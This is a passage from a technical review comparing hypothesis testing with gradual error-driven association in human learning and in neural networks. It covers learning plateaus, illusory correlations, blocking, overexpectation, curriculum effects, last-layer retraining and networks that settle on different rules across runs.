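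$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Growth is proportional both to what the network has learned so far and to the error that remains. It is slow at first because $a$ is small and slow at the end because the error is small, which gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In a shallow network, with one layer of weights, growth depends only on the remaining error, so every mode covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time:

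$$b(t) \approx s\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

The table uses $\tau = 1$ and a starting value of 0.001.

| Time | Deep: strong mode | Deep: weak mode | Shallow: strong mode | Shallow: weak mode | Deep network's output for "salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 2.33 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
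| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The deep network learns half of the strong mode by time 1.3 and half of the weak mode by 3.5, whereas the shallow network learns half of both by 0.7. Lowering the starting value to 0.0001 delays the deep network's halfway points to 1.7 and 4.6, but going from 10% to 90% of a mode takes as long as before. Smaller starting weights can therefore make the plateau arbitrarily long compared with the jump.

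The weak mode in this network grows from the first step, and the network keeps the strong mode when it learns the weak one. To an observer, however, the network would seem to adopt one rule and then a second. The modes do not compete, because each follows an equation that does not depend on the other. Learning can therefore happen in stages without hypothesis testing or cue competition.

The last column shows what Saxe and colleagues call an *illusory correlation*. At time 2, the deep network gives an output of 0.47 for a salmon being able to fly, although every training example of a salmon labels it as unable to fly. The strong mode, which doesn't distinguish between the two animals, contributes up to $+0.5$ to this output. The weak mode eventually contributes $-0.5$, but the network learns it later, so the error appears and then goes away. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children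 who claim, for example, that worms have bones. Psychologists have used such beliefs as evidence against associative learning, because nobody taught the children these beliefs.

In the shallow network, the two contributions grow together and cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues prove that shallow networks never produce illusory correlations if the inputs are uncorrelated. The inputs were correlated in the earlier delta-rule example, where the spurious feature agreed with the core feature on 80% of trials, and the spurious weight rose and then fell even though the network had only one layer. A mistake that appears and then vanishes is therefore poor evidence that the learner tried a rule and rejected it.

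### A constant answer comes first

Networks tend to learn an answer that ignores the input before they learn even the strongest distinction between inputs. If 70% of the passages in a training set were code, a network at this stage would give every passage a 70% chance of being code. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trace this to *bias terms*, weights that add the same amount whatever the input is. A bias term acts like a feature present in every example. In the linear networks Rubruck and colleagues analysed, this makes the average answer the strongest mode, so the network learns it first.

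Convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits also gave a constant answer early on, even without bias terms, because the images resembled one another. When the researchers placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes, the networks no longer started with a constant answer.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained people for three days to match planets with sets of plants, where some plants went with many planets and others with only one. Early on, people became worse at rejecting the most common plants when these were wrong, as the networks did. A second group showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without this dip, so the dip isn't necessary for learning. The comparison is qualitative, and it can't show whether people have something like a bias term or were reacting to similarities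 between the planets.

A learner that gives the same answer to everything has a hypothesis in Krechevsky's sense. Gradient descent produces this behaviour without choosing among rules, because the network learns the average answer fastest.

### Sudden insight in people and networks

Löwe and colleagues gave the same task to 99 people and 99 neural networks. People saw a cloud of moving, coloured dots and chose one of two keys. For the first 400 trials, only the direction of motion predicted the right key, and the motion was often hard to see. Then, without any announcement, colour began to predict it as well. In 49 people, accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than in anyone in a control group, for whom colour never became useful. Of these 49, 39 also reported using colour. The steep rise came on average 130 trials after colour became useful, but the delay varied widely.

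The simplest networks had one input for motion and one for colour. Each network multiplied each input by a weight and a gate, added the two products and a little random noise, and chose its answer by the sign of the total. A penalty pulled both gates towards zero, and every update also included some noise. In 46 of the 99 networks, accuracy rose after an average of 175 trials, as suddenly as it did in the people who switched.

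When colour became useful, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others, but the colour gates were near zero in both groups, so the difference had no effect on their answers. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". The term is a little misleading, because colour had carried no information up to that point and the larger weights came from accumulated noise. The networks began learning about colour within about five trials of the change, when the updates to the colour gate grew, long before most of those that switched did so. The larger weights still made switching more likely. Giving them to a new set of networks raised the share that switched from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the updates, no networks switched suddenly.

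The similar numbers of people and networks that switched are weak evidence that the two learn alike. The researchers adjusted the inputs and learning rate to match human performance, and they arbitrarily set the strength of the penalty, which affects how many networks switch. A network matched to someone who switched was also no more likely to switch than any other. With a different kind of penalty or none, networks no longer reproduced the human pattern, in which only some people switched, after widely varying delays. The experiment does show that gradual learning can produce sudden, selective and delayed switches. By the end, the networks that switched had colour gates averaging 0.7, but their motion gates were still at 0.2, so they had not simply swapped one cue for the other.

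### Hidden progress in transformers

More recent work has looked for hidden progress in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Transformers use *attention*, which sets how much each position in the input draws on every other position. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The network quickly learned the first answer, which was a copy of the first number. For the rest, it mostly repeated the same output, and the loss stayed almost flat before dropping suddenly. During this plateau, the share of attention on the right positions was already rising.

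Gopalani and Hu then directly changed the attention to the right positions, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Multiplying it by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. A network that began with a fully trained attention layer had almost no plateau, while one that began with other trained parts still had one. The repetitive outputs also appeared early in training in the language models Pythia and OLMo, but that alone does not show hidden progress in their attention.

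In some language models, sudden improvement looks more like a matter of chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models of the same size can fall into separate groups of good and bad performers depending only on their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The split appears even with a continuous measure of performance, so a pass-or-fail score did not create it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia model and reports that abilities appear suddenly and at random when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs.

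Solving times can vary between seeds even when each run progresses steadily, as they did for parity, where the starting weights largely determined the solving time. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports predicting each run's jump from its earlier state in 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The jump was in induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Induction depends on an attention component that looks at the preceding token (a word or part of one). The order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A memoryless search would not allow such a forecast. The method works only for abilities whose precursor researchers already know, and in Howe's runs the precursor typically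 formed after about 84% of the time to the jump had passed.

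## Tests taken from animal and human learning experiments

Psychologists could not look inside their subjects, so they designed experiments in which different ways of learning would produce different responses. Most of these designs need only a sequence of trials and a record of the responses, so researchers can also run them on neural networks. Some of the designs distinguish hypothesis testing from gradual association, though blocking, the best known, mostly does not.

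### Reversing the answers before the learner solves the problem

In Spence's reversal test, the trainer swaps the correct answers while the learner is still at chance, which should slow a gradual learner but not a hypothesis tester. Bower and Trabasso ran three such experiments with people. According to Trabasso and Bower's later summary, two of the experiments reversed the correct answers for anyone who made an error after a set number of trials, ten in one experiment and five in the other. These people solved the problem with about as many errors as people for whom the correct answers stayed the same.

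This is weaker evidence than it looks. With the learning rate of 0.05 from the earlier example, undoing five trials of learning would take only about four extra trials, and undoing ten would take about seven. Someone answering at chance would make two to three extra errors in those trials. But the number of errors varies widely in such problems. Under the all-or-none model, the difference in mean errors between two groups of 40 people who average eight errors each has a standard error of 1.7, so a single experiment could easily miss an effect of two or three errors.

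The third experiment is much harder to reconcile with slow learning. On every second error, the experimenters said "correct" and reversed the answers at that moment. For someone at chance, the answers would switch about every four trials, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the relevant weight would drift between roughly $-0.1$ and $0.1$. People still solved the problem after the same average number of informed errors (errors they were told about) as people with fixed answers. They were told about only half their errors, so they probably needed about twice as many trials, but a slow learner should have done far worse. A delta rule with a very high learning rate might have done as well as they did.

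The revised hypothesis model, in which people compare each card with the previous one, also predicts this result. Whenever people were told they were wrong, the current and previous cards followed the same assignment of answers, so comparing them never gave people a reason to reject the correct dimension. In Trabasso and Bower's 1966 experiment, which used the same kind of task, the students also heard every dimension described in detail before they started. Such instructions probably encourage people to test rules, and an untrained network starts without a list of dimensions.

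Researchers could run the same test on a network by swapping the labels during its plateau and comparing it with a new network that trains on the swapped labels from the start. The strict hypothesis account predicts no difference. To see what gradient descent predicts, take the single linear neuron from earlier, with hidden weight $w$, output weight $a$ and output $awx$, and train it on squared error with labels equal to $x$. Let $p = a + w$ and $m = a - w$, so that $aw = (p^2 - m^2)/4$. While the output is small,

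$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx p, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \approx -m$$

The neuron learns the original answers by growing $p$ while $m$ shrinks. Swapping the labels reverses both changes, so the neuron learns the swapped answers by growing $m$. If the labels swap at time $T$, the neuron needs an extra time $T$ to restore $m$ to its starting size.

If $w$ starts at 0.02 and $a$ at zero, a new neuron reaches half its final output at time 4.6. If the labels swap at time 2, the output has reached only 0.5% of its final strength, too little to notice in a plot of the loss. But the neuron then needs another 6.6 units of time to learn the swapped answers, 2 more than a new neuron needs, because undoing the hidden progress takes as long as making it did.

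A larger network may not show this delay. If its hidden layer already represents the relevant feature, only the output weights have to change sign, so it could learn the swapped answers faster than a new network would. A delay would therefore be good evidence of gradual learning, but the absence of one would support the hypothesis account only if a probe also found that the network had learned nothing about the feature before the swap.

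### Blocking

In a blocking experiment, an animal first learns that cue A predicts an outcome. The experimenter then presents A together with a new cue B, followed by the same outcome, and finally tests B alone. A control group starts with an irrelevant cue instead of A. The animals that started with A learn less about B than the control group, an effect named after the psychologist Leon Kamin.

Both accounts predict blocking. In the associative account, A leaves little error for B to reduce. In the hypothesis account, a learner whose rule uses A makes no errors in the second stage, so it never looks for another rule. Blocking is harder to explain if the learner only strengthens links between cues and outcomes that occur together, because B occurs with the outcome equally often in both groups. Blocking is therefore evidence that a learner learns from errors, whichever account is right.

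The degree of blocking is more informative. With a learning rate of $\alpha$ and $n$ trials in the first stage, the delta rule reduces learning about B by a fraction

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

compared with the control group. At a learning rate of 0.1, five trials block 41% of the learning and 20 trials block 88%. However, the all-or-none model gives the same formula for a group average. If each trial gives a learner a chance $\alpha$ of adopting the rule that uses A, this fraction of the group has adopted it by the end of the first stage and learns nothing about B, while the rest learn as much as the controls. Only individual results can distinguish the two accounts, because one predicts partial blocking in everyone and the other predicts complete blocking in some learners and none in others.

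Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, derives the delta-rule formula and tests blocking in linear transformers. Standard attention, known as *softmax attention*, compares each new item with all the earlier ones. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory, a matrix $S$ that changes with every item. Plain linear attention and a variant called DeltaNet update it as follows:

$$S \leftarrow S + k^\top v, \qquad S \leftarrow S + \beta\,k^\top (v - kS)$$

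Here the vector $k$ represents the cue and $v$ the outcome. Plain linear attention only counts co-occurrences. DeltaNet subtracts its current prediction, $kS$, from $v$, which makes its update the Rescorla–Wagner rule for outcomes with several components. The memory changes while the network processes its input, but the weights stay fixed, so these experiments concern learning within one input, which is much faster than training.

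Qiao tested each update rule in isolation, then as part of small transformers trained on general association tasks but never on a conditioning experiment. The table gives the main results for the isolated rules and for single-layer transformers. On the blocking index, 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. PH-attention is Qiao's own variant, based on Pearce and Hall's idea that animals attend more to cues with uncertain consequences.

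| Update rule | Uses prediction error? | Blocking index, rule in isolation | Blocking index, trained network | Combined-cue test, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | No | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Linear attention with decay | No | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet | Yes | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| PH-attention | Yes | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 |

Blocking survived training in the networks with error-correcting rules, but the index was only about a tenth as large. Part of this drop may come from the measure, which compares the direction of the network's output with that of the outcome and ignores the output's size, so even a weakly learned cue can score well. Qiao therefore added a test that presents B together with a cue for a different outcome, to measure how far B pulls the output away from that outcome. This test gave the same ordering, with effects of about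 0.1 for the error-correcting rules. The results are better evidence of which rules produce blocking than of how much blocking they produce.

Blocking also depends on how the cues are encoded. In the formula, the input for two cues is the sum of their separate inputs. When the cues overlapped and Qiao rescaled the combined input, blocking by the isolated delta rule fell from 0.942 to 0.672.

Softmax attention, which most language models use, produced no blocking on its own and almost none in a trained network (0.014 on the combined-cue test). A language model may therefore learn about redundant cues in its prompt without much competition between them. This doesn't apply to training, where gradient descent still adjusts all the weights using a shared error.

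Training also left PH-attention's mechanism for giving each cue its own learning rate, based on that cue's past errors, close to its starting setting. The mechanism should have helped on a task that mixed reliable and unreliable cues, but PH-attention reached 75.5% accuracy and DeltaNet 75.9%. So a network that can adjust its attention to each cue, as animals seem to, may not learn to do so.

### Sharing, overexpectation and redundant cues

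When two cues appear together from the first trial, each usually ends up more weakly associated with the outcome than if it had appeared alone, an effect called *overshadowing*. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2025) reproduced it in a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other) based on a common type of cortical cell. Each cue had its own group of neurons, and the gap between the two groups' summed predictions and the actual outcome set the learning rate.

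After 100 trials with one cue, the model's prediction from that cue was close to 1, and it then learned almost nothing about a second cue. When both cues were present from the start, each contributed part of the prediction. Random starting weights gave one cue a somewhat larger share, and making one cue's input 20% stronger gave that cue a consistently larger share. Vafidis and Rangel built the summed prediction into the model, so these results illustrate the effects of a shared error but don't show that recurrent networks develop cue competition on their own.

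A larger share for the stronger cue does not by itself show that cues compete. In Qiao's experiments, linear-attention rules gave a stronger cue a proportionally larger share even when they had no error term. A better test is to train the same cue alone and alongside another cue, then compare the results.

*Overexpectation* distinguishes hypothesis testing from gradual association more clearly than blocking or overshadowing does. The experimenter trains two cues separately until each fully predicts the outcome, then presents them together with the same outcome. Under the delta rule, the combined prediction is about twice the actual outcome, so both cues lose strength even though the outcome still follows every time. Animals show this loss, and so did Vafidis and Rangel's model. A hypothesis tester with the rule "either cue predicts the outcome" would be right on every trial and have no reason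 to change the rule.

In networks, the overexpectation test works only with a loss that penalizes outputs for being too large, such as squared error. A classifier trained on the logistic loss, which has no such penalty, could learn gradually about every cue and still show no overexpectation.

The recurrent model also learned to ignore a redundant cue, which was never followed by the wrong outcome but added no information. The outcome occurred on every trial, the main cue appeared on 80% of trials, and the redundant cue appeared only on some of those. The prediction from the redundant cue rose at first and later fell to zero. When the main cue appeared alone, the prediction was too small, so that cue gained strength. The combined prediction then became too large when both cues appeared, so both lost strength. Only the main cue could regain strength, on the trials where it appeared alone.

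This took much longer than the other effects, especially when the cues nearly always appeared together. For a plain delta rule with equal learning rates, the redundant cue's weight eventually decays about three times more slowly when that cue accompanies the first one 87.5% of the time instead of 50%. Vafidis and Rangel suggest that this slow decay, together with scarce and ambiguous evidence, may explain why false inferences often persist in everyday life.

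In both studies, once the outcome stopped following a cue, error correction removed most or all of the learned response. In animals, a response lost this way can return after a delay, which suggests that the animal suppressed the old association without erasing it. Vafidis and Rangel's model does not reproduce this recovery. Qiao at first saw an apparent recovery of 8% in two-layer DeltaNet models, but it fell to 0.3% after controls for two artefacts, including a general bias towards the outcome. The delta rule is therefore a questionable guide to whether animals forget a spurious cue or only stop acting on it.

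### Features that people miss

Both accounts assume a given set of cues, but people and networks may not have the same cues available. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and convolutional networks to sort artificial figures into five categories. The figures consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. In the main experiments, overall shape predicted the category, and so did one other feature: the position of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

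Four kinds of test image showed which features a learner used. Some contained both features as in training, some contained only the shape, and some contained only the other feature. Conflict images combined the shape from one category with the other feature from a different category. The table shows the accuracy that each strategy should produce, with the category indicated by shape counted as correct for conflict images.

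| What the learner uses | Both features | Features in conflict | Shape only | Other feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| The other feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

People relied on shape and overlooked local features, such as a patch's position, even when shape was missing from 20% of the training images and the local feature predicted the category better. When shape competed with a feature of the whole figure, such as its overall colour, some people used shape and others used the competing feature, but they generally did not learn both. The hypothesis account predicts this for redundant cues. A Bayesian model with no prior preferences learned both features from the same images.

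The networks also tended to rely on one feature, but often on a local feature that people missed. The networks relied on this feature more when it became more predictive. Even networks that had learned to favour shape lost this preference when they trained on the new images. Gradient starvation can also make networks rely on one feature, so this behaviour is not specific to hypothesis testing.

In follow-up experiments, Malhotra and colleagues removed shape as a predictive feature, or told people what type of local feature to look for, and people still failed to learn the task. Competition from shape therefore does not explain why they missed the local features. The result fits hypothesis testing if people almost never draw these features from their pool of rules, and it fits gradual association if the learning rates for these features are close to zero. So a person and a network could learn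 in the same way and still end up using different features. A developer who looks through a training set for spurious features may also overlook some that a network will use.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

It is easier to tell whether a learner is using a simple rule or the full solution when the training set contains exceptions to the simple rule. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to classify drawings of bugs that varied in three binary features. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, so people who follow this feature alone should do worse than chance on those two.

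When rule-following bugs and exceptions appeared in a constant mixture, people classified 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first of five blocks. Judging by the strategy that best matched each person's answers, 48% of people were following the simple rule by the third block, while 25% had also learned the exceptions. A strict hypothesis tester would not follow the simple rule through a whole block, because it drops a rule after one error. It would keep a rule that is right 75% of the time for only four trials on average, and each block contained 12 exceptions.

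The researchers then trained one network per person on that person's sequence of trials. Each network had 32 hidden neurons, small starting weights and some noise in its hidden activations, and learned by gradient descent after every trial. Yet when the researchers classified the networks' answers by the same method, they found much the same mix of strategies as in the people. The fact that a learner's answers can be sorted into distinct strategies is therefore not evidence that it tests hypotheses. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate and the noise to human accuracy and assumed that 30% of the networks' answers were random, which makes the match less impressive.

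The order of the examples strongly affected both. In one condition, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last. Another condition reversed this order. Every condition contained the same total number of each bug.

| Order of training | People who knew rule and exceptions at test | Networks that knew rule and exceptions at test |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
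| Constant mixture | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions removed gradually | 19% | 29% |

Starting without exceptions helped, which is surprising because it gave the simple feature a head start. By the last block, however, half the examples were exceptions, so the simple feature no longer predicted the answer and the error signal for the other features was as large as possible. Part of the benefit could come from having seen exceptions recently. When the researchers gave every network an extra block with the original mixture, the benefit for exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The harm from gradually removing exceptions disappeared after the same block, so it was probably short-term forgetting.

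Rubruck and colleagues argue that gradually adding exceptions helps learners recover features they have learned to ignore. To test this, they first trained networks on a different task, which used either one feature or an XOR of two. After one-feature training, the hidden layer's activity varied along little more than one dimension, compared with about three after XOR training. Gradually adding exceptions then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in the one-feature networks and 1.8 points in the XOR networks. The difference between the two groups disappeared when the researchers froze the hidden layers at their starting weights, so it depended on what the hidden layers had learned.

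A second experiment, with 1,027 people, had similar results. Gradually adding exceptions raised the share of people who had learned them by the last block of training from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice, and from 51% to 73% after XOR practice. The associative account can accommodate this if earlier learning changes which features are available, but the delta rule doesn't include such a change. The hypothesis account can accommodate it only if earlier practice changes how likely people are to draw each rule.

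### Fast learning in context, slow learning in the weights

People also learn some tasks better when related examples are grouped, and other tasks better when the examples are mixed. Grouping helps when a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines and long ones, while mixing helps when the answer depends on a combination of features that is hard to put into words. Psychologists have explained this with two separate learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that adjusts associations gradually.

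Russin, Pavlick and Frank reproduced both effects in a single transformer in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024). The transformer could learn *in context*, from examples in its input without changing its weights, or *in its weights*, by gradient descent. The items had two features with eight possible values each, and the researchers showed the network 32 of the 64 combinations. In one version, a single feature determined the category. In the other, they rotated the category boundary by 45 degrees, so that both features mattered.

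An untrained network could learn only by changing its weights, and it always did better with mixed examples. When all the examples of one category came first, it forgot them while learning the other. The researchers then trained a network on many related one-feature tasks, which taught it to learn from examples in its input (in-context learning). This network could solve new one-feature tasks immediately, and it did better when the examples were grouped. On the rotated tasks, in-context learning mostly failed, so the network made errors, gradient descent changed its weights, and it again did better with mixed examples.

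Inference from context and learning through weight changes compete to reduce the same error, much as two cues do in blocking. If the network can already work out the answer from its context, little error remains to change its weights. *Inoculation prompting*, which asks a model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it doesn't learn the behaviour as a default, may rely on a similar effect.

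Russin and colleagues also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on a task in which an animal's colour determined one coordinate on a grid and its species the other. The models saw 9 of the 25 combinations in their prompts and did well on the rest, especially when the examples were grouped. They did much worse when the researchers rotated the grid so that each feature affected both coordinates. Unlike the small transformer, which had trained on grouped examples, these models had not been trained to benefit from grouping. Russin and colleagues suspect that they benefit because of the order of ideas in ordinary text, but didn't test this.

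These results make it harder to choose one account for a whole network. Gradient descent can slowly produce a network that picks up a rule from a handful of examples. The network's behaviour in context may then resemble hypothesis testing, even though its weights changed gradually. But fast learning is not necessarily hypothesis testing, because DeltaNet also learns within a single input, using the delta rule. A language model could infer the intended rule from examples in its prompt and still learn to rely on a spurious feature if a developer fine-tuned it on the same examples.

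## Whether a trained network holds one rule or a blend

Two tests of trained networks bear on how they learned, and so far the results conflict. The first checks what a network has encoded about a feature it does not use. The strict hypothesis account predicts that it encodes nothing, but networks usually do encode the unused feature, which counts against that account. The second test trains the same network many times on the same ambiguous data. If networks test hypotheses, different runs should adopt different rules that fit the data, while the delta rule predicts a similar mixture every time. Repeated runs often follow different rules, which favors hypothesis testing.

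### What a new last layer can recover

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it:

$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the activations and $w$ for the last layer's weights. Suppose a network trained on Spanish code and English prose had encoded only the language. Then $h(x)$ would be the same for Spanish code as for Spanish prose, and no choice of $w$ could separate them. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, any last layer would score 50% at telling code from prose. If a new last layer scores well above that, the earlier layers must encode something about code.

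Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this idea to test and repair networks. They trained image networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that differed in how often the background matched the type of bird. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, first with backgrounds and then with the birds on plain grey.

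| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird on 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches on 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Matches on 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| No backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any mismatched backgrounds, and its accuracy on mismatched images was below chance. Yet it classified birds on a grey background about as accurately as the other networks did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's raw score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. Suppose the background contributes 3 and the bird 2. The total is 5 when they agree. When the background indicates the wrong class, the total is $-1$ and the network misclassifies the image, but it still classifies the bird alone correctly. The delta rule combines cues in the same way. If a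 learner had only the background rule, the bird would contribute nothing to its score.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned features of birds. The paper's other main test avoids this problem. Its images have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The lower half, which is the core feature, is harder to classify and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the task. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new last layer on images in which the halves varied independently. The new layer recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the halves agreed on 99% or 95% of the original training images, networks with a new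 last layer did almost as well on all three tasks as a network trained on the lower half alone.

The exception matters because Yunis used the same pairing of digits with cars and trucks, and his probes recovered little about the photographs. A spurious feature that is much simpler than the core feature and always matches the label can apparently keep a network from encoding the core feature well. A few counterexamples are enough to prevent this, even if the network still makes mistakes on conflict images.

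Retraining the last layer is also a repair that takes little compute, but whether it works depends on the new data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that it helped a great deal when the new data had a better group balance than the training set, and did not help when the balance was the same. Retraining had earlier seemed to work even with equally unbalanced data, which would have meant that something in ordinary training was distorting the last layer. The researchers suspected *neural collapse*, in which the activations for each class bunch together around an average that the majority group dominates, but they did not find it within the usual length of training on four standard datasets. The last layer takes its weights from the correlations in whatever data it is fitted to, as it would under the delta rule.

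Some methods improve the balance without anyone labelling the groups. One that Hill and colleagues examined gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the original network's probability for the correct class. (It also adjusts for class size.) If the network gives majority examples a probability of 0.9 and minority examples 0.1, and $\gamma = 4$, each minority example counts about 25 times as much as a majority one. A minority group that makes up 5% of the data then receives 56% of the total weight.

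### When training suppresses a feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found more cases in which the unused feature is hard to recover. They created images each combining one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained probes on the upper layers of two standard image networks. Even before the networks were trained, the probes identified all three features better than chance, and colour perfectly from some layers. Because networks with random weights preserve so much information, a probe needs an untrained network as its baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline on their digit images and concluded that the networks had learned a non-trivial representation of the core feature.

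When two features predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's trained networks always encoded one of them much more clearly. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and probes could read the features from the untrained networks with the same order of ease. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than it was before training. Neither account in its simplest form predicts this decline, since a hypothesis tester would leave an unused feature alone and the delta rule would strengthen it.

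In another set of experiments, one feature always predicted the label and a second was correlated with the first to varying degrees. Training made the second feature less readable by about the same amount at most correlation levels, and slightly more readable only when the two features matched on 90% of images. Hermann and Lampinen had expected it to become more readable as the correlation rose. The delta rule offers a partial explanation, because a spurious weight decays slowly when counterexamples are rare. The networks with the highest correlation may have had some of that weight left. This does not explain why the feature became less readable than it was before training.

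The clearest problem for the probe argument comes from a task without images, in which each input had 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature that needs an XOR. The hard feature matched the label on 90% of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label on only 80% of examples. By the earlier calculation for these match rates, a memoryless hypothesis tester would show this preference only if it drew the easy rule more than twice as often as the hard one.

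Probes could decode the easy feature even when it predicted nothing, but they could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it. More powerful probes did little better. The network still held the separate input bits but had not combined them. A probe could recover a single bit about 80% of the time, even from the half of the input that belonged to an unpredictive feature. This is what starvation predicts for a feature that a network has to build, and it supports the earlier warning about probes that find nothing.

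Finding the unused feature is better evidence. It rules out a learner that encodes only what its current rule needs, as long as the feature is more readable than in an untrained network and did not come from earlier training. It does not rule out a hypothesis tester that keeps records about other features, as the value-based model of human choices described earlier does.

### Features that predict nothing

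Networks also learn features that have no correlation with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks. In the paper's model, core features determine the label and background features vary independently of it. The delta rule gives background features no weight on average, because they are equally likely to appear with either label.

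A ReLU neuron breaks this symmetry by responding to one class more than the other. Let $y$ be the label, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $z$ be the background feature's value, which is positive in training and averages $\mu$. Leaving out the shared error signal, the average push on the background weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[y z] = 0 \quad \text{(linear unit)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[y z\,\mathbf{1}(y = +1)\big] = \frac{\mu}{2} \quad \text{(neuron that fires only when } y = +1)$$

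The second push is as large as the push on a core feature of the same average size. So as a neuron becomes selective for a class, it also learns whatever tends to be present when it fires. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens even with *weight decay*, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, but not in linear networks.

The network classifies correctly as long as the background stays as it was in training. If the background values become negative, they reduce the input to neurons that should fire, and the network can fail even though the core features are unchanged. To the trainer, this failure would look the same as one caused by a shortcut, but removing the correlation between background and label would not fix it.

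Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy the internal activations of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that performs well on unusual images. The copies matched CLIP on familiar images, but on altered versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the average gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues connect this failure to feature contamination, but the experiment alone does not show that feature contamination caused the remaining gap.

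Neither simple account predicted this result, but it counts more against the hypothesis account, because a learner that adopts a rule about the core feature has no reason to change how it treats the background. The result also means that a feature found by a probe may have gained strength inside the network without ever having helped to predict the label. Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppressed irrelevant features does not necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies measured different things. A feature can become harder to read from a layer as a whole while individual neurons still depend on it.

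### Runs that end with different rules

There are at least two natural ways to combine two numbers from 0 to 3. One is addition that starts again at 0 after 3. The other compares the numbers' binary digits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each operation makes the four numbers into what mathematicians call a *group*. The two operations agree on 12 of the 16 possible pairs and differ on the rest. For example, combining 1 and 1 gives 2 under addition but 0 under the other operation. A network trained only on the 12 pairs where they agree could learn either one.

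In one experiment, researchers used two groups of 120 elements whose operations agree on 55% of pairs. They trained 100 networks on all the pairs where the operations agree, changing only the starting weights. About four networks learned one operation in full and about six learned the other. The rest got the training pairs right but followed neither operation on the remaining pairs. In a larger experiment with 10,000 networks and groups of 24 elements, 6.5% learned one operation, 0.5% learned the other and 93% learned neither.

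Only a few networks found a complete rule, some one and some the other, as hypothesis testers would. Most fitted the data without adopting either rule, which the strict hypothesis-testing account does not explain. But they were not simple blends of the two rules either.

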